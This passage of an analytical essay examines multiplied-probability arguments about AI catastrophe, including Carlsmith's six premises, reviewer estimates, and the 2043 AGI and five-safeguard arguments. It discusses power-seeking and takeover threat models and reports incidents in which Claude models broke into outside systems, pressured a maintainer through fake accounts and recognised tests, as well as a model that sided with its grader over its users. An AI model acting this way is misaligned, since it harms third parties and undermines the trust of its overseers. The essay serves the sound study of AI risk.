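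A list of six stages Trump must survive describes six ways he could fail but leaves success as whatever remains. Support theory predicts that readers will therefore judge failure more likely than if they had simply been asked who would win. A single vivid story of Trump's path to victory would probably have had the opposite effect. The experiments don't show which effect is larger in any particular forecast, so we can't correct for these effects by raising or lowering every estimate by a standard amount.

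Arguments about AI catastrophe can have the same weakness when they list many ways for things to go wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If somebody lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the right figure for each route is 2%, the total is only 18%. Few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance for an event that has never happened.

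### What to check in a multiplied estimate

The most revealing check is to suppose that the earlier stages have already happened, multiply the probabilities of the remaining ones, and ask whether you would bet at those odds. If Silver had done this in August 2015, he would have seen that his estimates gave Trump only a 25% chance of the nomination even after he had won the early states and outlasted most of his rivals. It also helps to write down why the earlier stages might have gone as they did, since whatever explains them will usually affect the later ones.

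For each stage, a reader should ask whether the event could still occur if that stage failed. If it could, the author needs to add the probability of the other routes. When an argument is built from alternative routes, the reader should ask whether they share a premise, as the theorems built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis did.

The next check is how much the answer depends on small changes to the estimates. Raising Silver's six stages from 50% to 70% each increases the total from 1.6% to 12%, which is within the range he later thought appropriate. If an author could easily have written 70% instead of 50%, the product is uncertain by a factor of seven or more, and a result such as "1.6%" is falsely precise. An author who never goes above 90% for any stage may be avoiding high numbers out of habit.

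Merging or splitting stages is another good test, because it shouldn't change the final probability. If an author gives 50% to each of two neighbouring stages but 40% to passing both, the estimates are inconsistent and at least one has to change. Estimating the final event directly, before looking at the product, can reveal the same problem. If the two figures disagree, the product isn't necessarily the better one.

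Finally, the reliability of the result depends on where the numbers came from. If many similar cases have reached a stage, we can measure how often they pass it, as websites do with customers. When no case has reached a stage, the number is somebody's opinion, and multiplying it by five other opinions doesn't make it more reliable.

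## Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument for AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. It divides the argument into six premises, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six probabilities, as Silver's forecast did. The result is about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Joe Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The foundation also invited outsiders to review the argument and give their own estimates, so we can see which premises people disagree about.

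### The premises and the product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands fairly accurately what it could gain from having power over people and its surroundings. This definition is less demanding than superintelligence because the system doesn't have to be better than people at everything.

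Power is useful for many different goals (a claim that others have tried to prove mathematically), so a planner with faulty goals may have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident, which leaves radioactive contamination that is hard to clean up. Unlike the contamination, a capable AI system might also work against the people trying to clean up.

The premises, with Carlsmith's probabilities, are that by 2070:

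1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion in total (65%).
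5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, so the chain rule applies:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises.

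The next table shows the total if one premise changes by ten points and the others stay the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if ten points lower | Total if ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Enormous damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
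| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

No single change makes much difference to the overall probability, but someone slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith is likely to be more pessimistic about several premises. Raising the first five premises by ten percentage points and the last to 100% gives 12.7%, while lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

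### Twelve reviews

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects reviews from twelve people. Their estimates of the overall risk run from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The highest is almost four million times the lowest. The median is about 3% and the mean about 17%. Nine of the twelve gave a figure for every premise.

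| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
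| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad thought APS systems were more likely than Carlsmith did. His total is tiny mainly because he gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. Replacing each of those figures with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total to 0.7%, about 30,000 times higher. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently.

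Some of the spread may come from reviewers interpreting the premises differently. The form they filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities of claims it described as imprecise.

Some people's probabilities for the six premises multiply to less than their own direct estimates of the overall risk. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Ben Garfinkel wrote in a comment on the reviews that he was surprised his figures came to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. Medians for the premises don't have to multiply to the median for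 the whole, so part of that gap may mean nothing.

### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's reply

Soares would have predicted those gaps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that Carlsmith committed the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. Whatever the subject, three such steps then produce about 12.5%, and six produce about 1.6%, as Silver's did. Carlsmith's 5% is between those two figures.

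Soares tested this on himself. He first assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to a three-premise version, which gave 77% overall. He then guessed that six premises would produce a lower number, filled them in quickly, and got 69%. The longer list adds one requirement, strong incentives, but he had given that 100%. Splitting the argument therefore lowered his estimate by eight points, even though he was watching for the effect.

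Carlsmith had already tried to guard against this problem with a three-premise version of the argument. He assigns 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones, and 20% to the misaligned ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

The short version's similar total is weak support for the original 5%. Carlsmith says that he tried to make the versions consistent and had become used to thinking in six premises, so he didn't arrive at the second 5% independently of the first. The short version also drops the requirement of strong incentives, so its total should be at least as high as the long version's 5.1%. It is slightly lower, though the difference is small enough to be rounding.

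He also reversed the argument by listing reasons to expect safety, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because any one of those reasons would be enough, so even cautious answers of 50% for each of six reasons would give a 63/64 chance of safety. He wants an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of these were 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%.

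Carlsmith answers that survival probably doesn't need all three. If humanity still had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of surviving when at least one was missing, its total chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a different model of AI risk, based on layers of protection. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how each layer will perform should think disaster more likely than it might first seem, because of how the layers relate to one another.

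Carlsmith also replies more generally that some claims require many things to be true. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be both attacked by a shark and struck by lightning, it would be a mistake not to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe contains at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that aligning it is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He also doubts that most of the risk comes from routes his premises leave out.

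Carlsmith is right that the number of steps should depend on the subject, but people can still hedge on each step, and the evidence from Kokotajlo, Garfinkel and Soares himself suggests that they do. We can't tell from that evidence how far to correct Carlsmith's number. Nobody knows whether the direct estimates are any better, and Soares's own estimate is high mostly because he disagrees with Carlsmith about the world, not about multiplying probabilities. For instance, he expects civilisation to respond badly to warnings.

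### Thirteen positive correlations out of fifteen

Soares also thinks that some underlying cause often links the stages of an argument, as the strength of Trump's support did. The reviewers' figures seem to offer a way to test this, by checking whether reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also tended to give another a high one. Somebody converted the probabilities to log odds (a scale that spreads out the values near 0% and 100%), calculated the correlation for each of the 15 pairs among the six premises, and found that 13 were positive. If each correlation were as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the others, the chance of 13 or more positive ones would be only 0.4%.

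The person who calculated the 0.4% figure put almost no trust in it, for good reason. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the 15 correlations aren't independent, because a reviewer who gave high figures throughout, such as Kokotajlo, pushes all of them up together. Soares gave only three figures, so the analysis spread two of them evenly over five premises, which may have made his answers look more uniform than they would have been.

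Even reliable positive correlations between people's answers would not show that the events depend on one another. Suppose Alice and Bob each estimate the chances that two unrelated machines will work. Alice trusts machines and says 90% for each, while Bob says 10% for each. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but neither thinks that one machine affects the other. Each can correctly multiply their two figures to get the chance that both machines work, which is 81% for Alice and 1% for Bob.

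One event can also depend heavily on another even when people's probability estimates for the two don't correlate. For example, everyone will say that a street is almost certain to be wet if it rains, and because their answers hardly differ, they can't correlate with anything. Carlsmith also asked the reviewers for conditional probabilities, so a reviewer who gave high figures for premises 4 and 5 may already have allowed for every real connection between them.

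The correlations do matter to a reader who can't decide which reviewer to believe. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right, the chance that both machines work is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. Averaging their estimates for each machine first would give 50% for each and only 25% for both. That is too low because if the first machine works, Alice is probably right, and the second will probably work too.

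The nine reviewers' figures in the table show the same effect. If we multiply each reviewer's six figures and then average the nine products, we get a risk of about 11%, but averaging the nine answers to each premise first and then multiplying those averages gives 5.6%, about half as much.

### Froolow's distribution

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, makes a different complaint in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, that a single figure for each premise hides how unsure people are. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk a set of questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. A computer then picked one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times.

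The results averaged a little under 10%, but more than half were below 3%, and about one in twenty was above 50%. Low results are common because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer makes the result low however high the others are. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% doesn't raise it.

If 90 of a hundred possible worlds have a 0.5% risk of catastrophe and the other ten have a 90% risk, the mean risk is about 9.5%, although no world has a risk near that. Someone who saw only the mean might prepare for a moderate danger when the real danger is either slight or overwhelming. It would be better to spend money on finding out which kind of world we live in, as Bates recommends.

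However, Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives a lot of weight to very small values. The chance of catastrophe that the 5,000 results imply is their simple average, which is nearly 10%. For the hundred imaginary worlds, the geometric mean would be about 1%, but a person who doesn't know which of those worlds they live in faces a 9.5% risk, because that is how often catastrophe would happen.

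Even that figure is probably too low as a summary of what the 42 people believed. Mixing their answers at random broke the link between how optimistic a person was about one premise and about the next. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the simple average rose to 17.3%. Bates admits that random mixing is fragile if the answers are correlated, but thinks the error is tolerable when the uncertainty is this large.

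### What had changed by December 2026

The first premise is nearly settled, more than 40 years before Carlsmith's deadline. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that a model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. Mathematicians completed the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 2004, and Axiom's agents took 24 days to finish translating it into Lean. These systems still fail at a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that its model matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of a set of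 real freelance projects. But Carlsmith's definition only requires systems to outperform humans at some tasks that bring power.

Strategic awareness is harder to establish. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related condition, situational awareness, in which a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models more often generated statements that they were being tested. Recognising a test is different from understanding the uses of power, but a probability much below 95% for the first premise would now be hard to defend.

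The case for strong incentives is also much better than it was. Carlsmith's main reason for doubt was that collections of narrow tools might do most useful work without planning. Companies now sell agents that carry out long projects, and the savings are obvious. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

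Treating the first two premises as certain raises the product from 5.1% to 9.9% if the other four stay the same, but those four should change too. When Carlsmith gave 40% to premise 3, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems have arrived in the 2020s, researchers have had far less time, and the later premises become more likely. Their arrival would also rule out some of the gloomier possibilities, such as a single machine that goes from harmless to all-powerful before anyone has worked with anything like it.

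Newer evidence somewhat supports Carlsmith's view that alignment is hard. He worried that developers would select systems for measurable good behaviour without controlling what the systems were trying to do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of one OpenAI model from successive stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. This is the kind of faulty goal Carlsmith had in mind, but the training run included no safety training, and seeking a good grade is not the same as seeking power. The UK institute also found that newer Claude models attacked real targets less often when it replayed an earlier incident. Those models were also more likely to say they were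 being tested, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests.

No AI system has done anything close to $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, so premise 4 has not come true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four smaller failures, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. In the incident that the UK institute investigated, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The models were recklessly pursuing tasks people had given them, which is weaker evidence for premise 4 than a model seeking power for its own goals would be.

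Carlsmith expected warnings like these, and much of his doubt about premise 4 came from the hope that people would respond to them. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). That is a sensible precaution for one company's tests, but it is weak evidence of whether a whole industry would give up a profitable system, so the probability of premise 4 should stay roughly the same.

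There is no direct evidence about premise 5, because nothing has yet tested whether people could regain control after a disaster on that scale. Soares thinks few systems capable of doing $1 trillion of damage would be incapable of killing everyone, so a large warning might never come. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith points to nuclear power, which some countries cut back sharply after accidents that did far less harm. But he had some sympathy with Soares's first point and was considering a higher figure for premise 5.

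Carlsmith thought correction was most likely to fail if AI began to speed up its own development. The evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reports that it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and neither came close. Together, these results justify modestly raising the probability of premise 5.

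Nothing that happened between 2021 and 2026 bears much on premise 6. Whether humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems would do with the future and partly on what makes a future good. Carlsmith gave this premise 95% and admitted that he hadn't thought about it much. The superforecasters gave it 40%, which on its own would reduce his original overall estimate from 5.1% to 2.2%.

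## Arguments that multiply many steps to conclude AI risk is low or distant

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and concluded that AI was a serious danger. Others have multiplied similar lists to argue that advanced AI is a long way off, or that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. These arguments can go wrong in the same ways as Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump, and events since 2023 have begun to test one of these arguments.

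### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. By "transformative" artificial general intelligence (AGI), they mean roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person would cost. They list ten things they think must happen for it to arrive by 2043, and they estimate the probability of each, assuming those above it on the list have happened.

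| Condition | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Somebody invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and mass-produce them | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
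| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The low total comes mostly from three of the ten conditions. Fast learning, low running costs, and chips and power multiply to 2.9%, while the other seven multiply to about 14%. Running costs have the largest effect. If they were certain to fall far enough, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Each of the last five conditions seems to lower the total only slightly, but together they multiply to 38%. Anyone who accepts those five estimates can't give transformative AGI more than a 38% chance, even if engineers are sure to solve every technical problem.

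Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a total above 10% would need unreasonably high probabilities, and that even 3% was unlikely.

### Conditional, but perhaps not necessary

The most detailed criticism is a long comment on the forum version of the paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. The commenter objects that the paper's list of steps doesn't let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. For example, if somebody invents very efficient software, the world may need far fewer chips. The commenter compares the estimate to a miscalculation of the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average. The correct answer is 50%, but someone who requires each quantity to be above its own average will get 1/32, or about 3%.

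Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, and that some of them would be far lower if they did not already assume progress towards AGI. His reply answers the objection that the paper treats its conditions as independent, but not the objection that the commenter's example illustrates. The five quantities in the example are independent, so conditioning changes nothing, and the chance that all five are above average is 1/32. The mistake is to require all five to be above average when only their sum matters. The commenter later admitted being unfair about running costs, because the paper's estimate of them allows for software much more efficient than the brain.

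They also disagreed about learning. The commenter pointed out that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once and pool what the copies learn. Sanders agreed, but thought this would help much less with tasks that a computer can't simulate, and struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming teacher by practising on children. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself because a computer can easily model the board and score the result. Companies developing self-driving cars have to pay for fleets and human supervisors, and in 2023 their systems were still learning more slowly than teenagers.

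An AI that was excellent at research might get around this problem by speeding up work on chips, robots and better AI without first mastering any physical job. The commenter thought this would become the main path to AGI if physical tasks turned out to be very hard, and Sanders himself mentioned a version of it.

In another comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the paper's two authors explained that they had assumed earlier, weaker systems would help build the chips and power stations needed to train AGI, but not that AGI itself would, since that would be "putting the cart before the horse". This is right about causes, but a conditional probability should also reflect evidence. If somebody has invented AGI algorithms by 2043, investors have probably been investing heavily in AI for years, which makes a large supply of chips more likely too.

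Sanders argued that the total was low because he was uncertain about every step, and that the commenter was the more confident of the two. But a 0.4% chance means being 99.6% sure that something won't happen, and doubt about each of ten steps can produce that certainty by itself, as it did with Silver's six steps. Sanders called forecasts above 60% for the algorithms "completely reasonable" and was willing to go higher on learning, but raising those two figures to 80% and 60% only brings the total to 0.8%.

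### The conditions in December 2026

The deadline is 2043, so no condition has finally failed, but several of the probabilities now look wrong.

The 60% for algorithms is too low, and something like 90% seems more reasonable. Sanders meant algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computing power. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI on freelance projects, in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% in November 2026. Models still fail at most of the projects, and Epoch AI's training-method test suggests they are weak at some kinds of research. An important idea may be missing, but researchers have about 17 years to find it.

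The 16% for running costs looks even worse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought meeting this condition would take at least a 100,000-fold improvement on current computing costs or on the brain's efficiency. Some skilled work has already become cheap enough. GitHub used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, with an AI bill of about $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). The engineer who led the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. If that means five people for a year (the team size is a guess), or about 10,000 hours, the AI cost $12 for each hour of human work it replaced, plus the wages of the people supervising it. Other work costs far more, such as Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme, which took 60 hours and about $100,000, or nearly $1,700 an hour. It is unclear how many kinds of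 work will fall below $25 an hour by 2043.

The 40% estimate for fast learning is too low for work that a computer can check and may be about right for other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap from Sanders's comparison of Go with driving.

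The steps involving robots, chips and power remain uncertain. Progress in software is little evidence about whether anyone can build a cheap robot that cleans a kitchen. But if AI is already profitable in the 2020s, companies have strong reasons to build factories and power stations, and plenty of time to do it, so the 46% estimate for chips and power is probably too low. Electricity is also becoming a political problem. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both American parties campaigned on utility bills that people blamed on data centres.

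The 70% chance that regulation won't derail progress may be too high. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, notes that the Trump administration temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models in June, and that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the American government to help pace progress. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none is law. To prevent transformative AGI until 2043, rules would have to last for many years and apply in China too.

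AI itself has caused only short delays so far. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The 90% estimate for this condition still seems fair.

No war, pandemic or depression had derailed AI by December 2026. The original probabilities of avoiding each kind of derailment multiplied to 60%. If the risks are spread evenly over the years, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding all three to about 65%.

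Changing algorithms to 90%, learning to 70% and running costs to 60%, while leaving the other seven figures alone, raises the total to 3.9%. That is ten times the original and above the 3% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought unlikely. Also raising robots to 80% and chips and power to 75%, on the grounds that early progress leaves more time to build them, gives 8.6%. These revised figures are rough, and the total may still be low mainly because it is a product of ten numbers. Robins, who considered the arrival of AGI as a single question, thinks it will most likely exist by 2040. He uses a definition that is easier to meet, but that probably explains only part of the gap between his estimate and the total.

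Even if the 0.4% estimate had been right, it would have been weak evidence that the danger was low. A system could help somebody make a weapon, or escape its developers' control, without cheap robots or a running cost below $25 an hour. Carlsmith's argument requires only AI that outperforms people at some tasks that bring power. Without the conditions on running costs and robots, the other eight figures multiply to 4.2%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stated explicitly that expensive superhuman AGI would not meet their definition, so a reader who treats their paper as evidence that AI will be safe until 2043 has changed the meaning of "AGI".

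### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, expects superintelligent AI but thinks people will probably survive it. He wrote *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* in response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. Adelstein lists five things that could prevent this and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

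| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

He originally gave the last one 30%. He lowered it after learning that advanced models might soon run on a personal computer, which raised the total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

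Adelstein does not find a 2.6% risk reassuring. He compares it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old, and adds a chance of about 8% that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe of similar size. He is arguing against people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. He points out that someone who thinks each of the five safeguards has a 90% chance of failing should put the risk at only 59%, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If each has an 80% chance of failing, the risk is 33%. To be 99% sure of catastrophe, a person would have to be about 99.8% sure, on average, that each safeguard will fail.

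One reader objected in the comments that errors in the 90% figures would be correlated, so Adelstein should not multiply them as if they were independent. Correlation is not a problem if each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, as Adelstein says his do. But someone's 90% figures may all come from a single doubt, like the one about whether Trump's support was solid or a fad. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that superintelligence is unmanageable and every safeguard will fail, and a 10% chance that they will all work. They would give each safeguard a 90% chance of failing, but would also put the risk of catastrophe at 90%. The 59% applies only to people who would still give each safeguard a 90% chance of failing after assuming that the earlier ones had failed.

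The book's title is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Adelstein's first safeguard, that nobody builds it, therefore doesn't count against the book. His fourth is that people stop in time, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want them to do. If people built superintelligence and ignored every warning, the risk would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, by Adelstein's figures.

### Hopes counted twice

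Harms argues that Adelstein commits the multiple-stage fallacy even though his estimates are conditional. Adelstein expects better alignment methods to succeed, citing techniques such as rewarding good behaviour through reinforcement learning, training in many environments, and reading the model's written reasoning. But he had already relied on much the same techniques when he gave ordinary training a 70% chance. If ordinary training has failed, those techniques have mostly failed too, so he shouldn't use them to justify another 70%.

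Harms had taken "ordinary training" to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms conceded that Adelstein probably meant current alignment methods in general. This weakens Harms's case against ordinary training but strengthens the complaint about double counting, because the broader meaning covers even more of the better methods Adelstein lists later. If the chance of those methods succeeding after the ordinary ones failed were 40% instead of 70%, the total risk would double to 5.2%.

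It helps to merge the two stages, as Harms suggests. Together they imply a 91% chance that people align superintelligence one way or another. Adelstein might defend that number, but it sounds much more confident than two separate estimates of 70%.

Adelstein also says that someone who finds these questions too hard, and gives each of the five stages a 50% chance of preventing disaster, would still get a risk of only 1/32, or about 3%. But Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Giving each of these a 50% chance makes the risk 25%.

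Harms is less convincing about near-misses. For a warning to save humanity, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms points out that five steps at 80% each give only 33%, well below Adelstein's 60%. But this is the same kind of multiplication that Harms had just criticised. Governments that had noticed the danger and united against it would probably have a better than 80% chance of agreeing on a ban. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that if doom requires every safeguard to fail, safety requires only one to work. That is true of the five safeguards together, but any one of them may still need several things to go right before it works.

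Adelstein told Harms that a sufficient warning might be the first time an AI commits a murder or runs a long-standing criminal enterprise. AI companies disclosed no incident that serious in 2026, but in one they did disclose, a Claude model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. That is evidence against Adelstein's description of existing models as "nice and friendly", and a reason to lower his 70% for ordinary training. Robins raised his estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, because the year's incidents were public and did limited damage, and both companies and officials reacted. Harms expects governments to respond to a serious warning by racing to build superintelligence themselves. The responses to the 2026 incidents have mostly been delays, temporary restrictions and draft laws, which fall far short of the worldwide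 shutdown that Adelstein's 60% requires.

Liron Shapira, a podcast host who puts the risk at about 50%, debated the five stages with Adelstein in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). Neither persuaded the other, but they agreed that a global pause might be necessary.

Robins used a longer list of Shapira's, with 11 claims that would each contradict the case for doom. His result depended less on the list than on the adjustments he made after multiplying. Multiplying gave similar probabilities of doom, 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in August 2026. But in 2025 he cut the figure to 3.4%, partly because earlier prophecies of doom had failed. In 2026 he decided that most of those discounts were mistakes, kept only one for the low estimates of expert forecasters, and arrived at 17.4%. Applying the 2025 discounts to the 42.2% would have given about 4%.

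### Ways around a stage, and ways to block one

Adelstein's argument, like Carlsmith's, lists things that must all go wrong before AI causes a catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith's original 5% is about twice Adelstein's 2.6%, though people usually cite the first as a warning and the second as a reassurance. Any hedging of the steps' probabilities towards 50% probably lowers both estimates, but it would make the risk look higher in an argument like Soares's, where survival needs several things to go right.

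People who use such a list to argue for safety have to show that every stage is necessary, because a catastrophe could happen without one of them. Harms gives the example of a world in which nearly all superintelligent systems are aligned, but a single rogue one holds humanity hostage with a weapon. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a rogue when alignment has otherwise succeeded, and Adelstein's last two safeguards are as likely to fail as before. This adds 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percentage points, which doubles his total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a similar problem if AI research can advance quickly without robots.

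People who use a list of stages to argue for danger have to show that nobody can block any of them. If governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence until researchers had solved alignment, the risk from misaligned superintelligence would be close to zero, however likely the other stages were. But somebody has to invent an algorithm or a cheap robot only once, while a ban has to hold every year and an alignment method has to work on each new system. A technical breakthrough is therefore stronger evidence that one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditions has been permanently met than a few years without a failure are evidence that a safeguard will last.

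## Power-seeking theorems: what changed when a verbal argument was made formal

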